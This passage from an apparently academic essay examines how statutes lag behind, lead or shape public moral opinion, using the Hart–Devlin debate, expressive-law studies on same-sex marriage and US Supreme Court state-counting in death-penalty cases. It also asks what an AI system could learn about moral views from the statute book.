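Switzerland's referendums on votes for women measured opinion exactly, but only among men. In February 1959, 67% of the men who voted rejected women's suffrage in national elections. In February 1971, 66% accepted it. The law changed as soon as a majority of voters wanted it to, so the results show no lag between voters' opinion and the law.

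The result could be very different if women's views were counted. If as many women as men had voted in 1959, the reform would have needed the support of about 67% of women to win half the total vote, since 33% of men favoured it. Consultative votes among women in Geneva and Basel earlier in the decade had produced larger majorities than that, although women in rural cantons may have been less keen. If women nationwide held similar views to those in the two cities, most Swiss adults already favoured women's suffrage in 1959, and the law lagged behind opinion by at least 12 years. A record of opinion that omits the people a law excludes will tend to make that law look more popular than it is.

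### Reforms that never happened

Most of these cases are famous because a reform eventually succeeded. Writers on legal history start from a reform, such as the abolition of the slave trade or the legalisation of same-sex marriage, and ask how long it took. Changes in opinion that never produced a law are much harder to find, since there is no resulting statute or court case to trace them from. Averaging the delay across the familiar cases would therefore make the law look more responsive to opinion than it is.

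In 1966 a Gallup poll found that 47% of Americans opposed the death penalty for murder and 42% supported it. Support then recovered and reached 80% in 1994. If Congress had abolished the federal death penalty in 1968, the episode would probably appear in histories of reform as an example of law following opinion after two years. Congress did not, and few people remember that opponents were once ahead.

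What writers think of a reform can also affect whether they notice it. For more than 40 years after 1969, most British people wanted hanging back and Parliament refused. This fits the definition of legal lag, and it lasted longer than the delay over assisted dying has so far. Yet it seldom appears in lists of overdue reforms, presumably because the people who write them don't consider bringing back hanging a reform.

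Legal leads have the opposite problem, because the length of a lead can be measured only if opinion eventually catches up, and governments often repeal laws that the public continues to reject. In 1990, Margaret Thatcher's government introduced the community charge in England, a flat-rate local tax that many people thought unfair to the poor. Her successor's government replaced it in 1993. A collection of long leads will contain *Loving* and omit the community charge, which makes it look as though the public usually comes to agree with laws it first opposed.

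Pollsters add their own bias by asking mainly about questions already in dispute. Gallup's series on same-sex marriage begins in 1996, three years after a ruling by Hawaii's highest court made such marriages a real possibility. If many people privately come to doubt a practice that no campaigner or court has challenged, there may be no poll to show it.

A fairer study would list changes in opinion without regard to what legislatures did, then follow each one for the same number of years. Gilens and Page's study of old survey questions comes close, but its four-year limit is too short for most of the cases above. Its list is also selective, since it contains only proposals that pollsters thought worth asking about.

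## How a change in law changes opinion

Most Americans did not approve of interracial marriage until about thirty years after the *Loving* ruling, and the ruling itself may have changed some of their minds. A law's expressive effect is its influence on beliefs and norms apart from its penalties. Barclay and Flores (2014) point out in *Backlash, Consensus, or Naturalization* that researchers have paid less attention to this effect than to the influence of opinion on law.

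If laws have large expressive effects, agreement between law and opinion is weak evidence that lawmakers recorded what people already thought. The simple model of delay, in which the law closes a share k of the gap each year, can show why if opinion closes a share j of the gap as well:

dL/dt = k(M − L)

dM/dt = j(L − M)

Suppose the law starts at 40 and opinion at 60, with k at 0.1 and j at 0.05. They settle at about 53, mostly because the law has moved. If k is 0.05 and j is 0.1, they settle at about 47, mostly because opinion has moved. The gap shrinks at the same speed in both cases, so a researcher who measured only the gap could not tell which had moved more. If the researcher attributed all the movement to the law, they would also underestimate the delay, putting it at 1/0.15, or about seven years, when it is ten years in the first case and twenty in the second.

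### Law as information

Nay's idea that a statute summarises the polls comes from Richard McAdams, who thinks citizens read laws in much the same way. Most people have only a rough idea of what others approve of, while legislators have good reason to find out. A citizen who hears that the legislature has banned smoking in restaurants may infer that more people dislike smoke than she realised. She wants others to think well of her, so she stops smoking at the table, and in time she may come to share their disapproval.

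A new law can have a larger effect when people have misjudged what others think. Nadler (2024), in *Expressive law and social norms*, gives the example of white people in the segregated South who had begun to doubt segregation but kept quiet because they thought their neighbours firmly supported it. A law that revealed how many others had doubts could make it easier for them to speak.

People can also learn facts from laws. Drivers who see a double yellow line on a mountain road learn that officials think overtaking there is dangerous. Dharmapala and McAdams (2003) used Condorcet's jury theorem to explain why citizens might defer to such judgments. Suppose each of 101 legislators has a 55% chance of being right about whether something is harmful, and they judge independently. The majority will then be right about 84% of the time, so a citizen who is no better informed than a single legislator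 has good reason to trust the vote. But legislators often follow their party. If three leaders in effect decide how everyone votes, the majority is right only about 57% of the time.

All this depends on people believing that the law reflects what most others think. Someone who believes that lobbyists wrote a statute will learn from it only what lobbyists want. But if lobbyists did write it and people mistake it for the majority view, some will change their opinions to match, which may help make it the majority view.

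### Law as a focal point

McAdams also argues that law helps people coordinate. Suppose a smoker and a non-smoker are waiting on the same station platform. Each wants to get their way, but would rather give in than have a shouting match. The smoker values an undisturbed cigarette at 2, going without at 1 and a shouting match at 0. If p is the chance that the other person will object and refuse to back down, lighting up is worth 2(1 − p) on average, which is better than going without only when p is below one half. A "no smoking" sign might raise the smoker's estimate of p from 30% to 60%. He would then put the cigarette away, even if no police officer ever visited the platform.

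The sign works because both people expect it to affect the other. It has no such effect on someone who enjoys a row, a limit that McAdams acknowledges in University of Chicago Law School's *Why Do People Obey the Law?*

Coordination changes behaviour first, and opinion may follow. Psychologists have found that people who choose between two similar products later like the chosen one more and the rejected one less. By the same process, a smoker who gets used to going outside might come to think that smoking indoors is inconsiderate. But Nadler notes that this happens only if people see the behaviour as their own choice. A law with heavy penalties may therefore change what people do without changing their opinions.

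### Laws far from existing norms

Some laws fail to change even behaviour. Louis XIII banned duelling in France in 1626, and the authorities executed some of the officers who fought. Yet French officers fought some 10,000 duels in the last thirty years of Louis XIV's reign, and more than 4,000 officers died. In *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws* (2014; journal version 2017), Acemoglu and Jackson attribute such failures to witnesses' reluctance to report lawbreakers.

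In their model, each person has a preferred level of some behaviour, such as tax evasion, and meets a partner at random. People dislike departing from their own preference, and they dislike behaving very differently from their partner. The law sets a maximum. The government detects a violation by itself with probability η. Otherwise it relies on the partner, who can report only if he is obeying the law too, since a report brings the authorities to his own door. If a share q of the population obeys the law and reports violations, the risk to a law-breaker is:

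risk of a fine = η + (1 − η)q

With η at 0.05, the risk is about 90% in a town where nine in ten people obey the law, but only 24% where two in ten do, even though the fine and the police are the same in both. Law-breaking reduces reporting, which encourages more law-breaking.

The speed of a reform therefore matters. Acemoglu and Jackson compare a sudden, drastic tightening of the law with a series of small steps to the same limit. They assume that policing is weak and that people care mostly about behaving like their partners, including those from the previous generation. After the sudden change, everyone in the new generation breaks the law at first. Older people, who are still subject to the old limit, don't report them, because a partner forced to obey the new limit would behave very differently from them. Some law-breaking then persists indefinitely. With small enough steps, each generation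 complies, and its behaviour becomes the norm for the next. In a plain-language summary, Acemoglu and Jackson give the example of smoking bans, which began with places such as restaurants and cinemas and later reached private offices.

This is a proof about a model in which "norm" means what people do, so a French officer could have given up duelling and still thought it honourable. The mechanism is not strictly an expressive effect, since fines cause much of the change. It also applies mainly to prohibitions, since a law allowing same-sex couples to marry can take effect without anyone reporting their neighbours. But the model does explain how a society can ignore a strict statute for generations, and why such a statute would be a poor guide to that society's norms.

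### What the marriage ruling changed

The psychologists Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck used the American rulings on same-sex marriage to test the information theory. In *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage* (2017), they distinguished what people thought of same-sex marriage from what those people believed other Americans thought.

Before the Supreme Court decided *Obergefell*, researchers ran an experiment with more than 1,600 people, according to ABA Journal's *Supreme Court decision on gay marriage shapes perception of social norms*. Some participants read that experts thought a ruling for same-sex marriage was very likely, and others read that experts thought it was very unlikely. Those who read that it was likely believed that other people were more accepting, and were more accepting themselves.

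Tankard and Paluck then surveyed 1,063 different people several times in the months before and after the actual ruling. This time the participants' own views did not reliably change, but their estimates of other people's support rose sharply. Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans’ Views Toward Abortion Change?* reports that the pattern held for both liberals and conservatives. It puts the jump in perceived support at twice the growth in personal support over the previous 15 years. National polls recorded growth of about 20 points in that time, so the jump would be about 40 points if taken literally. That seems too large, and the comparison may use a different scale.

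The experiment had a comparison group, but it measured attitudes just after people had read one persuasive article. The surveys followed a real event over several months, which makes their result on personal attitudes more convincing. But they had no comparison group, because nearly everyone in the country heard about the ruling. People also saw the celebrations that followed, including the White House lit in rainbow colours, and these could have raised their estimates of public support as much as the ruling did.

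Tankard thinks personal opinions are harder to change because they are tied to other beliefs, such as religious ones. Perceived norms could still change attitudes over several years, which a study lasting a few months would miss.

### Anti-gay bias before and after legalisation

Longer studies compare states that changed their laws at different times. *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced implicit and explicit antigay bias* (Ofosu, Chambers and colleagues, 2019) used about a million responses collected over 12 years from visitors to Project Implicit, a website that offers psychological tests. Explicit bias is what people report feeling, and the site measures implicit bias by how quickly they pair words and images representing gay or straight people with good or bad words.

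Both kinds of bias were already falling before states legalised same-sex marriage. Afterwards they fell at "roughly double the rate", according to the study quoted in Pacific Standard's *Legalizing Gay Marriage Reduced Homophobia*. In the 15 states that had not legalised it before *Obergefell*, bias had been falling but then rose after the ruling.

The faster fall is consistent with an expressive effect, but a state is most likely to legalise same-sex marriage when local opinion is changing fast. The same campaign might persuade legislators one year and more voters the next. Eric Hehman, one of the researchers, accepts in a statement from McGill University (2019) that law and opinion may influence each other. The website's visitors are also volunteers, and the mix of visitors can change. Ofosu and colleagues partly addressed this sampling problem by checking their results against 10,870 respondents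 to the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey.

The contrast between states that chose same-sex marriage and states that had it forced on them is less clear than it looks. Courthouse News counts 35 states that had legalised it before *Obergefell*, but only about half did so through legislatures, voters or state courts. Federal courts ordered the change in most of the others, including conservative states such as Utah and Oklahoma. So the difference between the 15 remaining states and the rest was partly one of timing. The rise in bias in those 15 states also coincided with the start of a bitter presidential campaign, and Hehman told Inverse that he suspected the increase had since faded.

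Studies that interview the same people more than once avoid the problem of a changing sample. Flores and Barclay (2016), in *Backlash, Consensus, Legitimacy, or Polarization*, did this before and after the Supreme Court's 2013 marriage decisions. Anti-gay attitudes fell most among residents of states that had newly introduced same-sex marriage. But these attitudes might have fallen faster in those states even without the change in law.

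Findings from other countries are mixed. Tarik Abou-Chadi and Ryan Finnigan (2019) found that acceptance of gay people rose in European countries that gave same-sex couples legal recognition. *Effects of Same-Sex Legislation on Attitudes toward Homosexuality*, which uses World Values Survey data from 1989 to 2014 and includes countries outside Europe, reports that such laws affected only people who were already generally supportive. If that is right, a law might raise average support without changing its opponents' minds.

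*Law and Norms* (Lane et al., 2023) isolates the effect of law on opinion by comparing nearly identical acts on either side of a legal limit. Where the limit for drivers is 0.08% blood alcohol, for example, driving at 0.079% is almost identical to driving at 0.081%, except that only the first is legal. If people think the second is much less acceptable, the law must be the reason. The study had about 7,000 participants in Britain, the United States and China, and found that legal limits affected what people saw as socially acceptable. This is the clearest evidence that the expressive effect exists. But few people have deep convictions about such a small difference in blood alcohol, so the effect could be much smaller on a subject like marriage or abortion.

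### Backlash

A reform can also turn people against it. The political scientist Gerald Rosenberg argued in *The Hollow Hope* (1991) that courts rarely produce social change without help from the other branches of government. Nearly ten years after the Supreme Court ruled against school segregation in *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), little more than 1% of black children in the former Confederate states attended school with white children. The figure rose steeply only after Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which let federal officials withhold money from segregated schools.

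The legal historian Michael Klarman went further, arguing that *Brown* strengthened the most extreme segregationist politicians in the South. On his account, this backlash eventually helped the civil rights movement, because their violence against protesters was shown on television and won northern support for civil rights laws. In *From the Closet to the Altar* (2012), he described similar reactions to court rulings on same-sex marriage. In 2004, the year after the highest court in Massachusetts ruled for same-sex couples, voters in 13 states added bans to their constitutions. In 2010, Iowa voters removed three judges after their court legalised same-sex marriage.

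Benjamin Bishin and colleagues tested whether advances in gay rights make the public more hostile. According to UC Irvine's *Political science study co-authored by UCI debunks idea of public opinion backlash*, they surveyed more than 2,400 people in early June 2013. They combined experiments with a comparison of attitudes before and after that month's Supreme Court decisions, and found no backlash in opinion, even among groups predisposed to dislike gay people. Flores and Barclay found very little backlash.

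Klarman and Bishin could both be right. Most Americans already opposed same-sex marriage in 2004, so voters could pass the bans without anyone changing their mind. A ruling only had to alarm existing opponents enough to organise and vote. Such a backlash can reverse a reform but would barely show up in a poll. Anyone who treated the new constitutional bans as a record of changing opinion would then mistakenly conclude that the public had become more hostile.

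There is also some evidence of backlash in opinion, including the rise in bias in Ofosu's 15 states. *Homonegative attitudes after Obergefell v. Hodges* (Turnbull-Dugarte, 2020) compared 218 Israelis interviewed in the month before the ruling with 429 interviewed in the month after. The estimated chance that a respondent agreed that gay people should be free to live as they wish fell from 68% to 61%. If the ruling had no effect, a difference that large would turn up by chance about 8% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold. The fall was confined to women. Tel Aviv's annual Pride parade took place shortly before the ruling and may have raised the earlier figure. Israeli law had not changed, so the result concerns reactions to a foreign court.

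People can also react against a law by losing respect for law in general. In an experiment by Nadler and Elizabeth Mullen, strong supporters of abortion rights learned of a legal outcome that either matched or offended their views. Those whose views it offended were more likely to steal a pen they had borrowed. An unpopular ruling might therefore weaken the influence of later laws on unrelated subjects.

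### Surveys taken after a reform

The expressive effect is evidently stronger on some subjects than others. It was slow or weak for hanging in Britain and for abortion after *Dobbs*. On same-sex marriage, the law probably sped up a change that was already happening, though nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

Because of this uncertainty, a survey taken after a reform is a poor way to check whether the law recorded existing public opinion. Suppose a researcher compares 100 statutes with current polls and finds that 80 match the majority view. If most people came to support 25 of those 80 only after they passed, lawmakers recorded existing opinion in just 55 cases, but the comparison can't show which ones. Part of the apparent agreement may also be insincere, because some people stop admitting a view to pollsters once a ruling makes them think it has become unacceptable.

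A developer who only wants an AI to know what people think today can use all 80 statutes, including those that changed people's minds. But the 80% figure would exaggerate how well a statute passed last month represents the public, since the statute hasn't had time to change anyone's mind. It would also exaggerate the support for Nay's claim that law contains democratically endorsed values, if endorsement means that citizens held the values before their representatives enacted them. Even in Hart's segregated society, law and opinion would largely agree, though the laws might be sustaining the attitudes they matched.

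Polls from before a reform are much better evidence, especially alongside polls from similar places that kept the old law. Even these may not be fully independent of the law. Gallup's series on same-sex marriage, for example, began after the Hawaii ruling, so its earliest figure may already reflect some people's reactions to that ruling.

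## Moral views that law does not try to enforce

Even if a legislature updated its laws the moment public opinion changed, lying to a friend would still be legal. Nearly everyone thinks it is wrong to do so for selfish reasons, but hardly anyone wants the police to investigate. This gap between law and moral opinion resembles the 15-point gap that never closed in the simple model of delay, where lawmakers always aimed below public opinion. Unequal political influence can produce a lasting gap, but so can citizens who don't want the law to enforce all their moral views.

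### The harm principle and the Wolfenden Report

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that society may coerce people only to prevent harm to others, a rule now called the harm principle. He ruled out coercing someone merely for his own good or because others think his conduct immoral. Nor did he think that harm to others always justifies coercion. A shopkeeper who undercuts a rival may ruin him, but Mill would leave the shopkeeper alone because society benefits from competition. A legislature that followed Mill would therefore keep many acts legal that most people condemn, including some that harm others.

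A British government committee under John Wolfenden reasoned similarly in its 1957 report on prostitution and on sex between men, which was then a crime. The committee thought the criminal law should preserve public order and decency, protect citizens from what is offensive or injurious, and prevent the exploitation of vulnerable people. It considered private morality beyond those purposes to be "not the law's business". It therefore recommended legalising sex in private between consenting men, but added that it did not mean to condone private immorality.

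### Devlin and Hart

Devlin (1959), in *The Enforcement of Morals*, praised the Wolfenden report but rejected its principle. He pointed out that a killer cannot defend himself against a murder charge by showing that his victim asked to die. If the criminal law existed only to protect individuals, Devlin argued, the victim should be able to refuse that protection. He concluded that the law also protects a moral principle, the sanctity of life.

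He then extended the argument to morality in general. People form a society partly by sharing ideas about how to live, such as monogamy. Devlin thought a society could fall apart if that agreement dissolved, so it was entitled to defend its morality by law, just as it defends its government against treason. He saw no theoretical limit to this power, but he did see several practical ones. He thought lawmakers should respect liberty and privacy, and should act slowly on new moral questions because indignation may fade within a generation and leave the law without support.

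Devlin required more than majority disapproval. He wanted a judgment on which any twelve people, drawn at random, would probably agree after discussion. This is a demanding threshold because, if 90% of the public hold a view, twelve random people will all hold it at the outset only 28% of the time, though discussion might persuade those who disagree.

In *Law, Liberty, and Morality*, Hart defended a modified version of Mill's principle. He explained the rule that a victim's consent is no defence to murder as paternalism, since legislators may want to protect people from their own decisions. This was a concession, because Mill had ruled out coercing adults for their own good. Cuypers, who defends a qualified moral conservatism, counts it among the revisions Hart made to handle awkward examples. Hart also saw no evidence that societies collapse when their sexual morality changes. If Devlin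 meant that a society is its shared morality, then any moral change would by definition destroy it, yet England continued to exist after the English changed their minds about divorce.

Devlin later replied that immorality could threaten a society, as subversion can, and that he had never claimed every immoral act does. This weaker claim is more plausible but much harder to test. Mill's harm principle has trouble with remote effects too. Simmonds (1998) notes in *Law and morality* that an act that harms nobody today might contribute to a general decline in morality and so cause diffuse harm later. If such effects count, the principle could permit nearly all the legal enforcement Devlin wanted.

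The two men disagreed less about the reform itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Devlin is often wrongly believed to have wanted private sex between men to remain a crime. In 1965 he publicly joined other senior judges in supporting the change, which Parliament made for England and Wales in 1967. The new law did not mean that the public approved. In the 1987 British Social Attitudes survey, 64% of respondents said that sex between two adults of the same sex was always wrong. Fear of AIDS had probably raised the figure, but it was already 50% in 1983.

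### A lie to a friend

Suppose Tom promises to help his friend Anna move house. On the day, he tells her he is ill, then goes to the beach, and she pays £200 for a removal man.

Mill's principle would let a legislature consider a penalty, because the lie cost Anna money. But under the philosopher Joel Feinberg's version, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the legislature must also consider whether the penalty would work and whether something equally effective would have fewer drawbacks. Proving the offence would require a court to examine Tom's health and his private messages. Anna can discourage him without that intrusion by refusing to help him next time.

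Someone on Devlin's side would start from the wrong itself, so the £200 would matter less, but they would still let Tom go. Legal moralists, as philosophers call this side, treat immorality as a reason to punish that other considerations can outweigh. Michael Moore, a present-day legal moralist, accepts some reason to criminalise even treachery among friends, but thinks considerations such as liberty and privacy outweigh it. Antony Duff thinks the criminal law should deal only with public wrongs, which would probably exclude Tom's lie from the start.

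So whichever theory legislators accept, the statute book will contain nothing about Tom, but a good deal about other lies, such as those people tell under oath or to get money. An AI that knew only the statutes might conclude that lying is wrong in court and in business but acceptable between friends, though many people would say it is worse to deceive a friend than a tax office.

### Differences that faster lawmaking would not remove

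Enforcement causes other problems besides intrusion. Moore argues that a ban on prostitution leaves the trade to people willing to break the law, and that the resulting profits attract organised crime. A legislator who thinks prostitution is wrong may therefore vote to keep it legal. *The So-Called Hart-Devlin Controversy* concludes more generally that it is better to have no rule than an unenforceable one. Devlin thought adultery that breaks up a marriage was as harmful to society as bigamy, and that the only reason to keep it out of the criminal law was that a ban would be hard to enforce.

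Legislators sometimes pass laws despite these drawbacks. They punish domestic violence, for example, even though enforcement intrudes on the home. The legal scholar Jeannie Suk points out that some protection orders amount to "state-imposed de facto divorce", whatever the woman wants.

Legislators also ban harmless conduct so that people can coordinate. When Sweden switched to driving on the right on 3 September 1967, driving on the left became illegal overnight, but Swedes had not suddenly decided that it was immoral. In a 1955 referendum, 83% of voters had opposed the switch. Lawyers call such conduct *malum prohibitum*, wrong because it is prohibited, as opposed to *malum in se*, wrong in itself. But once everyone else drives on the right, keeping left is also wrong in the ordinary sense, because it may kill somebody.

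Some rules make sense only to a reader who knows how officials will enforce them. Under police guidance in England and Wales, officers normally act against speeding drivers only at 10% plus 2 miles per hour above the limit, which is 35 where the limit is 30 and 79 where it is 70. A council that wants to keep traffic below 35 has a reason to post a limit of 30, even if neither it nor the residents think driving at 32 is wrong. Here the text and the practice differ from the start, whereas officials stopped enforcing old adultery statutes after opinion had changed.

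Legislators and judges may also protect a right to do what most people think is wrong. In 2006, members of Westboro Baptist Church, a small congregation in Kansas, picketed near the funeral of an American marine with signs such as "Thank God for Dead Soldiers". Few Americans can have thought the picketing was decent, but in 2011 the Supreme Court ruled, by eight votes to one, that the Constitution protected the picketers from paying damages to the marine's father.

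If a court could detect and fine selfish lies at no cost and without prying, some people would want it to, but a believer in free speech would protect the picketers even if fining them cost nothing. People can take a similar view of private conduct. Devlin observed that nine men in ten may disapprove of what the tenth is doing and still say that it is not their business.

### Lay judgments and American criminal codes

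In *Justice, Liability, and Blame* (1995), Robinson and Darley tested how closely ordinary people's views on punishment match American criminal law. In each of 18 studies, about thirty people read several versions of a crime story that differed in a few details. For each version, they chose no conviction, conviction without punishment, or a sentence on a scale from one day in prison to death. Robinson and Darley compared the answers mainly with the Model Penal Code, a model statute from 1962 that many states have drawn on.

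One study describes a locksmith who decides to rob a coin dealer's safe. Another describes a bystander who sees someone push a victim into the water and does not throw the victim a float. The criminal sentences below correspond to the average scores on the scale.

| Story | Average sentence | Would not punish | Model Penal Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locksmith goes to check that the safe is still there | about a week | 73% | same grade as the completed theft |
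| Police catch him opening the safe | 1.8 years | 0% | same grade as the completed theft |
| Locksmith takes the coins | 3.4 years | 0% | full liability |
| Bystander lets a stranger drown | about 7 weeks | 52% | no crime |
| Parent lets their child drown | 1.2 years | 31% | same liability as causing the death by an act |

Participants were more lenient than the Code towards the locksmith's early preparations. Their views were closer to an older common-law rule, under which an attempt begins only when the crime is near completion. Updating the law faster would not have removed this disagreement, because the Code's newer rule fitted their views worse than the old one.

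Participants were harsher than the Code towards the bystander. Although most states impose no duty to rescue a stranger, 79% wanted to convict him. Only 48% wanted to punish him, so nearly a third wanted a court to find him guilty without punishing him. Legislators have long had reasons not to punish such failures. In his notes on a draft penal code for India in 1837, Thomas Macaulay wrote that the law must generally do no more than prevent positive harm, and leave the duty to do good to public opinion, morality and religion. Robinson and Darley had no evidence that people once agreed with the law on this and later changed their minds, so we can't assume that the law is lagging behind moral opinion.

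They did find what looks like a real delay in the law on sexual offences. The Code's drafters, working in the 1950s, treated rape as less serious if the victim was a voluntary companion of the attacker. Participants around 1990 did not, and most states had recently dropped such rules. People and codes agreed on many basic points, such as excusing some mentally ill offenders and punishing deliberate harm more than careless harm.

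The studies can't show how much of the criminal law conflicts with public opinion, because Robinson and Darley chose many topics where they already suspected a conflict. The samples were also small and not random. Even with a random sample of about thirty people, a result of 79% would be compatible with a true figure between roughly 60% and 90%. Robinson and Darley later found a more mixed result on attempts in *Objectivist Versus Subjectivist Views of Criminality*, where people agreed in part with the modern codes.

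In *Criminal Law's Core Principles*, Robinson argues that lawmakers should build on principles of justice that people already share. He acknowledges that many writers doubt such principles exist. In 2010, for example, Donald Braman, Dan Kahan and David Hoffman argued that people agree about clear cases of theft and violence but disagree much more on culturally contested matters.

The punishments people want are also an imperfect guide to what they think is wrong. Cushman (2008) found that people judge whether an act is wrong mainly by the actor's state of mind, but judge blame and punishment by the harm caused as well. When the police arrived in time, the locksmith's average sentence fell by nearly half, though his intention was the same. If Cushman is right, people would probably think the two acts about equally wrong. A criminal code could therefore match public opinion on every sentence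 and still mislead an AI system that used sentence length to measure wrongness.

### What legal silence shows

A lawful act may be one that nobody minds, a wrong that is too burdensome to punish, or something a person has a right to do however badly others think of it. An AI might therefore learn little about moral opinion from the bare fact that an act is lawful. Suppose most people condemn 100 out of 1,000 kinds of conduct, and the legislature bans 30 of those 100 and, for the sake of coordination, 90 of the other 900. Most people then condemn 70 of the 880 lawful kinds, or about 8%, compared with 10% of all kinds.

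| | Most people condemn it | Most people do not | Share condemned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlawful | 30 | 90 | 25% |
| Lawful | 70 | 810 | 8% |

In this example, the system starts with a 10% estimate of the chance that people condemn a given kind of conduct. The estimate falls only to 8% if the system learns that the conduct is lawful, but rises to 25% if it learns that the conduct is unlawful. A system that assumed people condemn all unlawful conduct would therefore be wrong about three-quarters of it. The real proportions are unknown, and they surely differ between criminal law and parking regulations.

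Knowing why each ban exists would help a great deal. In the example, a system that set aside the coordination rules would have 30 bans left, all on conduct that people condemn. Ordinary people also consider a rule's purpose when they assign blame. *The letter versus the spirit of the law* reports that someone can escape blame for breaking the letter of a law if he respects its spirit, and can be blamed for violating the spirit even if he keeps to the letter. For example, most people would probably forgive a driver who stopped in a loading bay to help an injured cyclist.

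Preambles, committee reports and debates often give the purpose of a ban, though legislators may vote for the same ban for different reasons. The penalty is another clue, since small fixed fines more often go with regulation and long prison sentences with condemnation. Legislators leave much less of a record about conduct they have never banned. The Wolfenden committee explained why it wanted to lift a ban, but no committee has had to explain why the law allows Tom to lie to Anna. Treating law as only a lower bound, as Kolt and colleagues do, leaves room for wrongs that are legal but doesn't identify them. To identify them, a developer needs other evidence, such as surveys or ordinary conversation, in which people often complain about unreliable friends.

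## Courts that use statutes as evidence of moral opinion

Some courts already use statutes as evidence of moral opinion, roughly as Nay wants AI systems to do. When the US Supreme Court decides whether a punishment is unconstitutionally cruel, it counts the states that allow that punishment. The European Court of Human Rights similarly compares the laws of its member countries. Lawyers have debated these methods for decades, so the weaknesses are well documented.

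### Evolving standards of decency

The Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids "cruel and unusual punishments". In *Trop v. Dulles* (1958), a soldier who had deserted for less than a day in wartime challenged a law that took away his citizenship, and won. Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote that what the amendment forbids depends on "the evolving standards of decency that mark the progress of a maturing society". He noted that only two other countries punished desertion this way.

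Warren's phrase mixes prevailing moral opinion with critical morality. Standards can evolve in any direction, but "progress" and "maturing" imply that later standards are better. *Evolving Standards Under Pressure* (Mascetti, 2026) describes how the Court divided the test into two steps in *Gregg v. Georgia* (1976). The justices first look for objective evidence of public attitudes, mainly statutes and the sentences that juries choose. They then judge for themselves whether the punishment is out of proportion to the crime, so the number of states that allow a punishment can influence the ruling without deciding it.

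The Court has called legislation the "clearest and most reliable objective evidence of contemporary values" and has usually trusted polls less. In *Penry v. Lynaugh* (1989), it set aside surveys showing opposition to the execution of people with intellectual disabilities, and suggested that legislators were the right audience for them. That makes sense if legislators respond promptly to opinion, but if they don't, the Court will also be slow to recognize changes in opinion.

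### Counting the states

In *Stanford v. Kentucky* (1989), the Court allowed states to execute people for murders committed at 16 or 17. Of the 37 states with the death penalty, 15 exempted 16-year-olds and 12 exempted 17-year-olds. The Court considered this too few to show a consensus against such executions. Offenders under 18 had received only 45 of the 2,106 death sentences imposed between 1982 and 1988, but the Court gave this little weight because people under 18 commit a much smaller share of capital crimes than adults do.

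*Penry* also allowed the execution of intellectually disabled people, since only two states had banned it. Thirteen years later, in *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the Court reversed itself. By then, 18 states with the death penalty had such a ban. The Court said the number mattered less than "the consistency of the direction of change". It considered the trend especially strong evidence because laws that protect violent criminals are usually unpopular.

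*Roper v. Simmons* (2005) overruled *Stanford*. Again, 18 states with the death penalty exempted the group at issue, this time offenders under 18, but only five had adopted the exemption since 1989. The Court reasoned that the slow pace mattered less because so many states already had the rule and no state had moved the other way.

*Kennedy v. Louisiana* (2008) concerned a man sentenced to death for raping his eight-year-old stepdaughter. Six states allowed such a sentence. The Court ruled five to four that the death penalty is unconstitutional for raping a child if the offender neither killed nor intended to kill the victim.

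| Case | Who would be exempt | Exempted by states with the death penalty | Exempted by all states | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Stanford* (1989) | Offenders aged 17 | 12 of 37 (32%) | 27 of 51 (53%) | execution allowed |
| *Atkins* (2002) | Intellectually disabled offenders | 18 of 38 (47%) | 30 of 50 (60%) | execution barred |
| *Roper* (2005) | Offenders under 18 | 18 of 38 (47%) | 30 of 50 (60%) | execution barred |
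| *Kennedy* (2008) | Child rapists who did not kill | 31 of 37 (84%) | 45 of 51 (88%) | execution barred |

The total of 51 in *Stanford* includes the District of Columbia, and both totals in *Kennedy* include the federal government.

Even a simple count of statutes requires decisions about what to include. In *Kennedy* the Court left out Florida, which still had a statute, because Florida's highest court had ruled in 1981 that the punishment was unconstitutional. The Court also missed a 2006 act of Congress that made child rape a capital offence under military law, which neither side's lawyers had mentioned. A blogger noticed the omission after the ruling, but the Court declined to rehear the case.

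The count in *Kennedy* also seems to have been a poor measure of public opinion. A national Quinnipiac University poll in July 2008 found that a little over half of voters supported the death penalty for child rape, which nearly nine in ten jurisdictions did not allow. Some people may think that a child rapist deserves to die and still oppose a law allowing the execution. The Death Penalty Information Center's *At Suggestion of the Trump Administration, Mississippi Enacts New Capital Sexual Battery* (2026) describes the practical objections that social workers and victims' groups raised with the Court. Families might hide abuse by a relative who could be executed for it, and a rapist facing death either way would have less reason to let the only witness live.

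### The dispute over the denominator

In *Stanford*, *Atkins* and *Roper*, fewer than half of the states with the death penalty barred the kind of execution at issue, but more than half of all states did. The justices in all three cases disagreed about whether to count states without the death penalty.

Justice William Brennan, dissenting in *Stanford*, wanted to count states with no death penalty as evidence of a consensus against executing young offenders. Justice Antonin Scalia replied for the majority that the question was whether Americans thought young offenders should be exempt from a penalty that adults face. He compared Brennan's method to counting states that ban all betting as evidence of a consensus that betting on cockfights is inhumane.

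By 2005 Scalia was in the minority. The majority in *Roper* said that *Stanford* should have included the states without a death penalty in its count, because a state that rejects the penalty for everyone necessarily rejects it for juveniles. Scalia's dissent likened this to "including old-order Amishmen in a consumer-preference poll on the electric car".

The right denominator depends on the purpose of the count. If the Court wants to know how many states would tolerate the execution of a 17-year-old, the majority in *Roper* was right to include the states that have abolished the death penalty. But the legislatures of those states have never had to decide whether 17-year-olds are less to blame than adults, so their statutes are no evidence on that question.

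Each method also gives odd results. If 26 states abolished the death penalty, counting all states would show a majority against executing anyone for any crime, including mass murder. Some opponents of the death penalty would welcome that conclusion, but it would make the particular crime or offender irrelevant. Leaving out abolitionist states can make the country look harsher when it has become more lenient. Suppose 20 of the 38 states with the death penalty, or 53%, exempt juveniles. If four of those 20 then abolish the death penalty, the share falls to 16 of 34, or 47%, which is no longer a majority.

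### The direction of change

Courts that consider the trend in legislation as well as the number of states face another difficulty. Scalia pointed out in *Atkins* that when nearly every state with the death penalty allowed a punishment, new laws could hardly do anything but restrict it. The consistent direction of change that impressed the Court showed mainly that no state had yet repealed a recent reform.

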